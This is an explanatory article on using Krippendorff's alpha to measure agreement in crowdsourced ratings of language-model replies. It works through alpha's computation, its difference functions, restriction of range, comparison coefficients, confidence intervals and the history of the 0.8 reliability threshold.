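# Krippendorff's alpha and outlier removal in crowdsourced ratings of model outputs

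## How crowd ratings of model outputs become training labels

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely several people agree when they independently score the same things. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff introduced it in 1970 for content analysis, the branch of communication research in which trained readers classify newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material. Artificial intelligence researchers now also use it for ratings of text written by language models. The raters are often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. When alpha is low, some researchers delete the ratings furthest from the others and compute it again.

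The ratings matter because other models are trained on them. Some are automatic evaluators, which replace human judges in later experiments. Others are reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce whatever scores well.

### From a reply to a label

Suppose someone in an online chat says their sister moved to Canada in March and they miss having dinner with her every Sunday. A language model replies that this sounds lovely and that they should invite her over this Sunday. The conversation and the reply together make one item to rate. Four crowd workers read it separately and score the appropriateness of the reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Their ratings are 4, 3, 4 and 1.

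The researchers collect ratings for hundreds or thousands of such items and compute an agreement figure across all of them. If agreement is lower than they want, they can gather new ratings or filter the ones they have. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found that teams that filter must also decide which measure and cut-off to use to identify bad ratings, and whether to discard a whole item or everything from one annotator (anyone who rates items, crowd worker or not). Published studies often don't report these decisions. A team can also delete single ratings, and the 1 is the obvious one to delete for the Canada reply.

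The researchers then combine the remaining ratings for each item into a single number, usually the mean, which becomes the label. The Canada reply gets a label of 3 with all four ratings, or 3.67 without the 1. Finally, the researchers train a model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply, adjusting the model to shrink the gap between its prediction and the label. Training doesn't use the individual ratings, so a reply that split the annotators between 1 and 5 can have the same label as a reply they all rated 3.

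Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020), in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, built an evaluator this way. Alpha for their 3,600 ratings was 0.431 and rose to 0.815 after they deleted 895 ratings.

Some reward models are trained on ratings collected in much the same way. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 contractors score responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The more common method is to show annotators two or more responses and ask which is better. The NVIDIA team preferred separate scores partly because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked at least three annotators to rate each response and added two more when the helpfulness ratings were more than two points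 apart. They then kept only the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most. This filtering and other checks excluded about half of the annotations collected.

### What the numbers 1 to 5 mean

A five-point scale of this sort is called a Likert-type scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Strictly, a Likert scale combines one person's answers to several related questions, whereas a crowd worker usually answers a single question about each quality of a reply.

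The points on such a scale are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. A worker might give a 1 to gibberish and a 2 to anything off topic, but struggle to choose between a 4 and a 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, would lose no information.

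Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. If the points on the scale are renumbered with different spacing, a different reply can have the higher mean, even though the annotators' judgments haven't changed. Suppose one reply receives four ratings of 3, and another receives 1, 2, 4 and 4. On the usual numbering, the first reply has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. If the five points are instead numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the second has the higher mean, 8.75 against 7. That spacing is extreme, and a milder one would overturn fewer comparisons.

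Training can repeat the assumption that equal numerical gaps between ratings matter equally. Many models trained on such ratings learn by minimising the squared difference between prediction and label. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) judged their own evaluator by squared error. They note that this treats a prediction of 1.4 for a true answer of 1 as exactly as bad as a prediction of 2.6 for a true answer of 3, which is not always appropriate in their view.

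Researchers have disagreed for nearly a century about whether to do arithmetic on ordinal data. Likert recommended adding or averaging a person's answers to several related questions, and some statisticians still defend that practice because the usual methods are robust. Syiem and Velloso report much wider agreement that answers to a single question do not justify methods that assume equal distances between ratings. A label averages several people's answers to one question, so it is harder to defend than the averages Likert recommended. Developers mostly average anyway, because a mean is easy to compute and gives the model a single target.

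### Why several people rate each item

A rating depends on the reply and on the rater's taste and attention that day. If a team gathers only one rating per item, it cannot tell these influences apart. With ratings from several people, it can at least see how much they differ, and the mean depends less on any one of them.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded model outputs from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571. The reliability of the panel means, measured with a related statistic called the intraclass correlation, was 0.802. The two statistics are not interchangeable, but the figure for the panel means was higher, as expected, so the researchers based their analyses on panel means and majority verdicts.

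Three to five annotators commonly rate each item. They are rarely the same people from one item to the next, because a large job is split among many workers who each do a small part. In the dialogue dataset of Zhao and colleagues, each of 900 items received four ratings from a pool of 185 workers, or about 19 ratings per worker. Four workers on an item make six pairs, so the dataset contains 5,400 cases of two workers rating the same item. Since 185 workers form 17,020 possible pairs, two workers shared about 0.3 items on average, and at least two thirds of the pairs shared none.

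Pairs of raters tend to share more items when the pool is smaller. Hashemi and colleagues had 24 judges rate 250 artificial dialogues, with three judges per dialogue, so each pair of judges shared between two and three dialogues on average. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators for HelpSteer2 and reported that they seldom gave several annotators the same set of samples.

Thin overlap makes it hard to assess an individual worker. If a worker's ratings are low on average, the worker may be strict or may have drawn poor replies, and a handful of shared items is too few to tell which. Thin overlap also restricts the choice of statistic, since several older measures of agreement require two fixed observers or a complete table of ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha partly because it can handle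 any number of observers, ordinal data and missing ratings. Crowd data has all of these features, which largely explains alpha's popularity there.

### Reliability and validity

Hayes and Krippendorff call alpha a measure of reproducibility, meaning whether different people who work independently from the same instructions produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. Reliability in this sense is about whether the ratings would be similar if the annotators were replaced, for example if another four workers had read the Canada reply.

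Ratings of appropriateness are valid if they measure appropriateness rather than something else, such as politeness or length. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023), a post on the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, uses bathroom scales to illustrate the difference between validity and reliability. Weighing a person repeatedly makes the measurement more reliable, but it still measures weight, even if somebody mistakes the reading for the person's height.

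Annotators can make this sort of mistake together, by misreading the concept in the same way or drawing the same wrong conclusion from a vague instruction. In the Canada example, three of the four workers may have rated the reply's friendliness and overlooked that the sister now lives in another country. If so, the label is better evidence of friendliness than of appropriateness, even though their ratings agree closely.

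A research team that pursues agreement too hard can end up with labels that are consistent but wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by their violence. The team focused on getting high agreement between its annotators and achieved it, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

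SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) estimated the reliability of each panel's mean rating. For coherence, it was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, high enough that either panel on its own would have looked like a sound source of labels. But the correlation between the two panels' means was 0.04 for coherence and no higher than 0.07 for any of the four qualities, where 0 would mean no linear relation. A model trained on one panel's ratings would have learned almost nothing about the other's.

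Each crowd worker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four workers' ratings at slightly above 0.6, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' ratings did differ between systems. The crowd ratings are therefore close to useless for deciding which system writes better summaries, though this does not prove the experts right. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores, which may account for some of their agreement. Narayanan does not identify why the two panels differed and concludes only that they are not interchangeable.

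Several researchers told Harvey and colleagues in interviews that high agreement does not imply correctness. They still tried to reach high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data.

### Random and systematic disagreement

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by momentary lapses from disagreement caused by stable tendencies, and illustrates each with two annotators who check the same claims twice. Both annotators first mark it true that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but on the second pass one of them, tired or distracted, marks it false. This disagreement is random because nothing about the claim or the annotator would have allowed anyone to predict the slip. The annotators also check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One marks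 it true both times and the other false both times, because only the first has medical expertise. This disagreement is systematic and would probably recur on the next medical claim.

Raters often disagree systematically because they use the scale differently. In a study by Hashemi and colleagues, 24 judges scored user satisfaction from 1 to 4 and differed widely in how often they gave each score. The researchers had assigned the dialogues at random, so the generous judges are unlikely to have simply received better ones. The judges' habits were also regular enough that a small network, trained with separate settings for each judge, reproduced their individual patterns on dialogues it had not seen in training.

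*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that a learning system can cope with unreliable data as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out over many examples. If the disagreement forms a pattern, the system also learns that pattern, and its test results look better than they should because the test labels contain the same pattern.

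A consistent pattern in a worker's ratings can reflect a considered opinion, such as a dislike of flattery. Kraus and Kroll would call this kind of disagreement signal, at least in tasks where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, and they argue that researchers should preserve it. A worker who gives a 5 to nearly everything is just as consistent, but those ratings provide no information about the replies.

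A rating does not record why the worker gave it. The fourth worker may have given the Canada reply a 1 because they skipped the conversation, because they rate everything severely, or because only they remembered where the sister lives. In all three cases, the recorded ratings would be 4, 3, 4 and 1. When ratings disagree, what does an agreement figure show about them, and what happens to the labels if researchers delete the ratings that disagree?

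## How Krippendorff's alpha is computed for ordinal ratings

Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is one minus their ratio:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

When annotators agree perfectly, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of the same reply differ, on average, as much as two ratings of different replies. Alpha can also fall below 0, by chance in a small sample or because annotators disagree systematically. In *CLARA* (2026), a study of software that assesses teamwork, human ratings of one quality had an alpha of −0.085.

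The Canada reply shows what one item adds to Dₒ. Its ratings of 4, 3, 4 and 1 make six pairs, with gaps of 1, 0, 3, 1, 2 and 3 points. If each disagreement is weighted by the square of its gap, the six weights sum to 24 and average 4. Squaring the gap is one example of a difference function, the rule for how much each kind of disagreement counts. Computing alpha requires choosing such a function, and the same ratings can have quite different alphas under different ones.

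### A worked example

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, uses a table small enough to check by hand. Four annotators, A to D, gave twelve items values from 1 to 5, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Items with identical ratings share a row:

| Rated | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Items 5 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
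| Item 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Item 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Item 11 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Item 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Item 12 | – | 3 | – | – |

The calculation excludes item 12 because it has only one rating and nothing to compare it with. This leaves 40 ratings of eleven items. The other gaps in the table don't exclude any more ratings, so item 11 stays in with its two ratings.

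The next step is to count which values occur together on the same item. Krippendorff counts every pair twice, once in each order, and divides an item's counts by one less than its number of ratings. Item 2, rated 2, 2, 3 and 2, has twelve ordered pairs: six of 2 with 2, three of 2 with 3 and three of 3 with 2. Dividing by three turns these into 2, 1 and 1, which sum to the item's four ratings. Item 6, on which all four annotators differed, adds a third to each of twelve cells. The sums over all eleven items form the coincidence matrix:

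| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The diagonal holds the agreements, 32 out of 40. The totals show how often annotators used each value. The matrix doesn't record who gave which rating, so alpha treats annotators as interchangeable.

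Because of the division, every rating counts once, so an item with four ratings has twice the weight of an item with two. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) follows this convention but mentions that other statisticians have proposed a different weighting. The choice can matter when a team collects extra ratings only for contested replies, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2. If the team computes alpha before discarding any ratings, the contested replies get more weight than the rest.

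### What each disagreement costs

The simplest difference function is the nominal one, which equals 1 for any mismatch. The cells off the diagonal sum to 8, so Dₒ is 8/40, or 0.2. To compute Dₑ, Krippendorff pairs each of the 40 ratings with each of the other 39. Of these 1,560 ordered pairs, 1,216 do not match, so Dₑ is 0.779 and alpha is 0.743.

Nominal alpha suits categories such as "question" and "request", but on a rating scale it would weight a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. The interval function squares the difference between two ratings, so gaps of one, two, three and four points count as 1, 4, 9 and 16. This assumes equal distances between neighbouring points, which ordinal scales don't justify.

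The ordinal function replaces the unknown distances with counts of ratings. Imagine all 40 ratings lined up from lowest to highest: nine 1s, then thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The distance between two scale points is the number of ratings from the middle of one group to the middle of the other, and the cost is the square of that distance. From the 1s to the 2s, the distance is half of nine plus half of thirteen, which is 11, so the cost is 121. From the 4s to the 5s it is half of five plus half of three, which is 4, so the cost is 16. For points further apart, all the ratings between them count too: the distance from 1 to 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5, or 22.5. In general, for points c and k with nᶜ and nᵏ ratings:

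cost = (½nᶜ + all ratings at the points between + ½nᵏ)²

A scale point that nobody used adds no distance. The three functions give these results:

| Difference function | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.200 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 47.3 | 256.1 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 0.433 | 2.872 | 0.849 |

The units of disagreement don't matter, since they cancel in the ratio. (The ordinal figure matches the alpha of the dialogue dataset after Zhao and colleagues filtered it, but this is a coincidence.) Item 6 accounts for half of the observed disagreement under the nominal function and about three quarters under the other two, because squaring gives wide gaps more weight. Hughes (2021), in a paper describing the *krippendorffsalpha* software package, warns that reducing this effect by using absolute gaps instead of squares makes the estimates substantially too low.

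In Krippendorff's example, a one-point disagreement at the bottom of the scale counts more than seven times as much as one at the top, only because his annotators used the low values more. The order could be reversed in another dataset. Suppose that 100 ratings of a good language model consist of two 1s, three 2s, five 3s, forty 4s and fifty 5s. The distance from 4 to 5 is 45, and the distance across the whole scale is 74. Alpha squares these distances, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts 37 percent as much as the largest possible disagreement, compared with 1.4 percent in Krippendorff's table.

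The distance from 1 to 4 in these 100 ratings is only 29, so an annotator who gives a 1 where a colleague gives a 4 adds less than half as much disagreement as one who gives a 4 where a colleague gives a 5. Few people who wrote the rating instructions would agree with that weighting. The ordinal function preserves the order of the points, since a 1 against a 5 always counts at least as much as a 1 against a 4, but it doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is.

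In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) objects that alpha's ordinal disagreement penalties depend on the sample and are not straightforward to interpret. Gwet proposes fixed penalties, which for a five-point scale are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for gaps of one to four points. These are easier to explain and to compare between datasets, but they again assume that every one-point gap is equally serious.

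The term "ordinal alpha" is ambiguous. The documentation of Hughes's package defines the ordinal function as the squared difference between ratings, with equal steps, which is Krippendorff's interval function. On the table above, this function gives an alpha of 0.849, while Krippendorff's ordinal function gives 0.815. If a paper reports an ordinal alpha without naming the software or the function, readers cannot tell whether a difference of this size comes from the choice of function.

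The choice between the ordinal and interval difference functions can have little effect on alpha. For ratings of newspaper articles on a four-point scale, Hayes and Krippendorff obtained an alpha of 0.7598 with the ordinal function and 0.7574 with the interval function. The nominal function gave 0.4765, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring points.

### Alpha as a ratio of variances

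With the interval function, alpha has a simpler reading:

α = 1 − (average variance within items) / (variance of all ratings)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, derive the general formula from this one. The two are equivalent because the average squared gap between pairs of numbers is twice their variance. The Canada reply has a mean of 3, and its ratings lie 1, 0, 1 and 2 points away. The squares of these distances sum to 6, and dividing by three gives a variance of 2, half the average squared gap of 4 found earlier. The factor of two appears in both Dₒ and Dₑ, so it cancels.

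The formula also reproduces the interval result for Krippendorff's table. Eight of the eleven items have no variance, items 2 and 8 have a variance of 0.25 each, and item 6 has 1.67. The average across all eleven items, weighted by the number of ratings, is 0.217. The variance of all 40 ratings is 1.436, so alpha is 1 − 0.217/1.436 = 0.849.

Hughes connects this to a standard statistical model in which each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item and an error. In that model, alpha is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

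α = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Under this interpretation, the alpha of 0.431 in the dialogue dataset means that about 43% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between replies, and the rest came from differences between people rating the same reply. "Error" here includes any difference between two ratings of the same item, so careless mistakes, strict workers and considered minority views all lower alpha in the same way.

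### When nearly all the replies are good

Since alpha is a ratio, it can fall because annotators disagree more or because the items differ less. For example, two invented sets each contain 100 replies, with four ratings per reply. In the varied set, the replies range from terrible to excellent, and on each one three annotators agree and the fourth differs by one point. Twenty replies are rated 1, 1, 1, 2; twenty are rated 2, 2, 2, 3; twenty are rated 3, 3, 3, 4; twenty are rated 4, 4, 4, 5; and twenty are rated 5, 5, 5, 4. In the good set, fifty replies are rated 5, 5, 5, 5; thirty are rated 5, 5, 5, 4; and twenty are rated 4, 4, 4, 5.

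| | Varied set | Good set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings that match exactly | 50% | 75% |
| Widest gap on any reply | 1 point | 1 point |
| Average variance within items | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Variance of all ratings | 1.832 | 0.175 |
| Interval alpha | 0.86 | 0.28 |

Alpha is a third as high on the good set, even though annotators agree more often there. The variance within items is half as large, but the variance of all the ratings is only a tenth as large. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

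Alpha depends on how much the rated items vary, which is likely to affect anyone who collects ratings of strong language models. As models improve, more of their replies cluster at the top of the scale, so alpha can drop from one generation to the next even if the annotators are just as careful as before. A team could also raise alpha by adding deliberately terrible replies to the sample, even if nobody rated the ordinary replies more consistently. Comparing the alphas of two datasets is therefore informative only if their items vary to a similar degree.

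Rare categories have the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people and language models at yes-or-no coding of texts from published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed on more than 85 percent of these texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. In the extreme case, the ratings don't vary at all and alpha is undefined. This happened in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), where all annotators marked every reply as free of antisocial content. Agreement was perfect, but Dₒ and Dₑ were both zero.

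When one category is rare, alpha can also depend heavily on very few ratings. Suppose two annotators check 100 replies for harmful content. Both flag the same two replies, and each flags two more that the other passes. They agree on 96 replies, and alpha is 0.48. If one annotator changes a single answer to flag a reply that the other flagged, they agree on 97 replies and alpha rises to 0.65.

Artstein and Poesio think low alphas of this sort are justified, though some researchers call them a paradox and treat them as a defect of the statistic. Reliability in their sense requires annotators to tell categories apart. If 95 percent of the items belong to one category, two people can agree most of the time without looking at the items, so the real test is how they label the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that when two annotators use the rare category equally often, chance-corrected agreement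 is approximately the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also assigned. In the example of harmful content, each annotator flagged four replies, two of which the other also flagged. That gives 0.5, close to the exact figure of 0.48.

Their argument is persuasive for training data. A model trained on the good set above has to learn which replies deserve a 5 and which deserve a 4, and the ratings are poor evidence of that. But a low alpha doesn't show that the annotators were careless or that the scores were far off. Anyone who only wants to know whether the replies are acceptable can rely on these ratings, because no one gave a reply less than a 4.

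### Other agreement coefficients

Several other statistics correct for chance agreement and treat close ratings as partial agreement. They differ mainly in how they define chance agreement and whether they work with missing ratings.

**Quadratic weighted kappa** compares two annotators and weights each disagreement by the squared difference between their ratings, as interval alpha does. It estimates chance disagreement from each annotator's own distribution of ratings, whereas alpha pools everyone's ratings. If one annotator tends to score high and the other low, kappa treats some of the resulting disagreement as chance and comes out higher than alpha. The difference is usually small; in an example by Artstein and Poesio with two annotators and custom disagreement weights, weighted kappa is 0.8163 and alpha is 0.8156. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics,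 describes nominal alpha for two annotators as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version, although the two define chance differently.

Kappa's bigger drawback for crowd data is that it requires pairs of annotators who rated many of the same items. *SHOE* (2026) had five annotators score the same examples from 0 to 4, so it could report weighted kappa for every pair as well as an ordinal alpha of 0.566 for the group. In the dialogue dataset, most pairs of workers shared no items, so kappa could not be computed for them.

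**The intraclass correlation** is a family of coefficients that split the variance of ratings into parts. The one-way version for single ratings estimates the same quantity as interval alpha and is designed for items that each have a different random set of raters. Two-way versions also estimate how severe each rater is, and some then exclude severity from the error. These versions work best when the same people rate every item. *CLARA* uses interval alpha instead of the intraclass correlation because its design left cells empty.

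Ordinal alpha and the intraclass correlation can differ widely on the same ratings. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers scored the work of several AI systems, and ordinal alpha was 0.443 while a two-way intraclass correlation for averaged ratings was 0.888. The researchers attribute the difference to some reviewers scoring consistently higher than others, which lowers alpha but not the two-way coefficient. That is probably only part of the explanation, since averaged ratings are usually more reliable than single ones.

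**Gwet's AC2** addresses the problem of skewed ratings. Like alpha, it can be written as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). As ratings concentrate on a few scale points, chance agreement rises in alpha but falls in AC2. Gwet argues that only a small portion of ratings could have come from guessing, so it is wrong to estimate chance agreement as if all of them had. AC2's chance correction is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the scale, because random scoring would be expected to produce that pattern.

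When disagreements are weighted by the squared gap between ratings, over all five scale points, AC2 is 0.88 for the invented varied set and 0.98 for the invented good set. AC2 therefore ranks the good set higher, as exact agreement does, while alpha ranks the varied set higher. The choice between AC2 and alpha can also determine whether real data meet the usual standard of 0.8. For the newspaper ratings of Hayes and Krippendorff, again with squared gaps, Gwet reports an AC2 of 0.8476 and an alpha of 0.7574.

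AC2 can be high even when the ratings contain no information about the replies, which matters particularly for crowd work. Suppose workers never read the replies and click 5 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. In a large sample, alpha would be about 0, but AC2 would be about 0.99 because the scores are nearly the same. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) mentions a related concern that unbalanced data can inflate AC2, but still uses the coefficient to compare rounds of grading because the balance stayed the same between them.

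Studies handle this trade-off differently. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of data in software to a privacy vocabulary, used AC2 rather than alpha to decide whether its labels were reliable enough. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) reported both. Its registered plan was to use Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted coefficient for several annotators, but this changed because kappa requires a complete set of grades and ignores their order. Reporting both AC2 and alpha is sensible when ratings are skewed, since a high AC2 with a low alpha indicates that annotators give similar scores but don't reliably distinguish the items.

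Alpha needs only two ratings per item, whoever gave them, so it suits crowd data with gaps. Because it ignores who gave each rating, it can't show whether disagreement comes from a few severe workers or from everyone. It also doesn't correct for why ratings are missing. If workers skip the replies they find hardest, the remaining ratings will probably agree more than a complete set would.

### How uncertain an alpha is

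An alpha computed from a sample of items is an estimate that would vary somewhat from sample to sample. Researchers usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recompute alpha each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent confidence interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff illustrated the method with the newspaper ratings. Five observers judged from the tone of 40 articles how a political challenger would fare, on a scale from 0 (certain to lose) to 3 (likely to win). Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 ratings instead of 200, and 239 pairs of ratings of the same article. Ordinal alpha was 0.7598. From 10,000 bootstrap samples, they calculated a 95 percent interval of 0.7078 to 0.8078 and a probability of 0.9473 that the true alpha was below 0.80. The interval includes 0.80,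 but they concluded that a researcher who required that level would have a serious problem. For a required minimum of 0.70, the probability of falling short was 0.0125.

*Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha* (Krippendorff, 2006) details the procedure. Pairs of ratings are drawn at random and Dₒ is recalculated from them, but Dₑ keeps its original value on the grounds that it is generally more stable. Hughes tested this procedure on simulated data and found the intervals far too narrow. In some cases, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 74 percent of the time. One likely reason is that pairs from the same item share ratings, so 239 pairs carry less information than 239 independent comparisons would. Hughes's package drew whole items instead, but also kept Dₑ fixed.

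A year later, Hughes (2022) concluded in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* that fixing Dₑ was itself a serious mistake. Alpha depends on the ratio of Dₒ to Dₑ, and a new sample of items would change both, so treating Dₑ as known leaves out part of the uncertainty. In simulations with 64 ratings, intervals computed with Dₑ fixed worked well when the true alpha was low but rapidly became less trustworthy as it rose, and researchers most want to rely on them when alpha is high. Recalculating Dₑ for every bootstrap sample helped, but the intervals were still too narrow because small samples contain too many repeated items.

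Hughes also found that the usual formula underestimates alpha in small samples. The estimate was up to about 10 percent too low with 16 items and four annotators, and up to about 30 percent too low with four items and 16 annotators. To correct this, Hughes combines a slightly different estimate with the jackknife, which recomputes the statistic with each item left out in turn. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time. For the nominal ratings in Krippendorff's table, the customary interval runs from 0.459 to 1.000 and the jackknife interval from 0.228 to 0.951.

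These corrections matter much less for large datasets. For 1,937 air-quality measurements from Philadelphia, Hughes obtained an interval of 0.841 to 0.875 with the customary method and 0.835 to 0.880 with the jackknife. With 900 items, the dialogue dataset is probably big enough for either method.

However, a large number of items does not remove the uncertainty about annotators. Both of Hughes's methods resample items, so they estimate how alpha might change if the same sort of annotators rated other replies. For crowd work, it also matters how alpha might change with other workers from the same platform. Gwet calculated both kinds of interval for the newspaper ratings, using interval alpha. The interval was 0.672 to 0.843 when it allowed only for the choice of articles, and 0.627 to 0.887 when it also allowed for the choice of observers. The second interval is more than twice as wide as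 the one Hayes and Krippendorff had published for nearly the same alpha.

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement figure, and the twelve-item table shows why. When Hughes left out item 6, on which all four annotators differed, nominal alpha rose from 0.743 to 0.857. The jackknife intervals mostly overlap, at 0.228 to 0.951 with the item and 0.370 to 0.981 without it. Dropping one item moved the estimate above 0.8, but there were too few data to tell whether the true value was above or below that threshold.

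## Where the 0.8 standard comes from and what it can show

### From a remark to a rule

The 0.8 standard goes back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook *Content Analysis*. According to Reidsma and Carletta, he was commenting on studies in his field in which researchers coded texts by hand for two variables and tested whether they were correlated. He wrote that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8.

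A standard formula explains why unreliable coding has this effect. If the coders' errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one variable × reliability of the other)

For example, a researcher codes newspaper articles for how much they discuss crime and how pessimistic they are, and the true correlation between the two is 0.3. The table gives the correlation the researcher should expect to observe, and the number of articles at which a correlation of that size becomes statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level:

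| Reliability of both variables | Expected correlation | Articles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.30 | 44 |
| 0.800 | 0.24 | 68 |
| 0.667 | 0.20 | 97 |
| 0.500 | 0.15 | 172 |

The correlation shrinks steadily as reliability falls, with no abrupt change at 0.8. With 70 articles, the researcher would need a reliability of nearly 0.8 for the expected correlation to be significant, but with 200 articles, 0.5 would be enough. Krippendorff's remark is plausible for small studies, but it doesn't describe a general property of data.

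He added the condition that the disagreement must be random. A gloomy coder might overstate both crime and pessimism in the same articles, which would strengthen the correlation between the two and could produce a false finding.

Krippendorff's later wording was firmer. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes the 2004 edition of his textbook, in which he writes that it is "customary to require" an alpha of at least 0.800 and calls 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, he had been much more cautious about the lower boundary in 1980. They also quote him in 2004 calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

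The right level depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for text-coding software, summarises the advice in the 2019 edition. Researchers should aim for 1.000, accept 0.800 in most cases and reject anything below 0.667, but apply stricter criteria if their results could put someone's life at risk.

Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, in an influential paper that urged the field to adopt kappa. Carletta reported that content analysts generally regarded values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had been writing about alpha rather than kappa, but the two coefficients are nearly equal for unordered categories. Artstein and Poesio describe how researchers then tried to reach 0.8 or, failing that, 0.67. The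 field adopted these numbers without the original argument about correlations. In 2008, Carletta and Dennis Reidsma wrote that their colleagues often treated 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off".

Researchers also differed on the threshold. Artstein and Poesio cite a 2002 textbook in which Kimberly Neuendorf concluded that everyone would accept 0.90, that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, and that there was great disagreement about anything lower. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) puts the accepted threshold in computational linguistics at about 0.67.

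### Landis and Koch's verbal bands

Medical researchers mostly use a more lenient convention. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch divided the range of kappa into bands and gave each a name. Researchers now apply the names to alpha as well:

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff's later advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Reject |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight | Reject |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Reject |
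| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.6 to 0.667 | Substantial | Reject |
| 0.667 to 0.8 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
| Above 0.8 | Almost perfect | Acceptable in most cases |

The dialogue dataset's original alpha of 0.431 counts as moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but Krippendorff's standard would rule out using the data. The newspaper ratings have an alpha of 0.76, which is "substantial" agreement under one convention, but Hayes and Krippendorff call it a modest degree of reliability.

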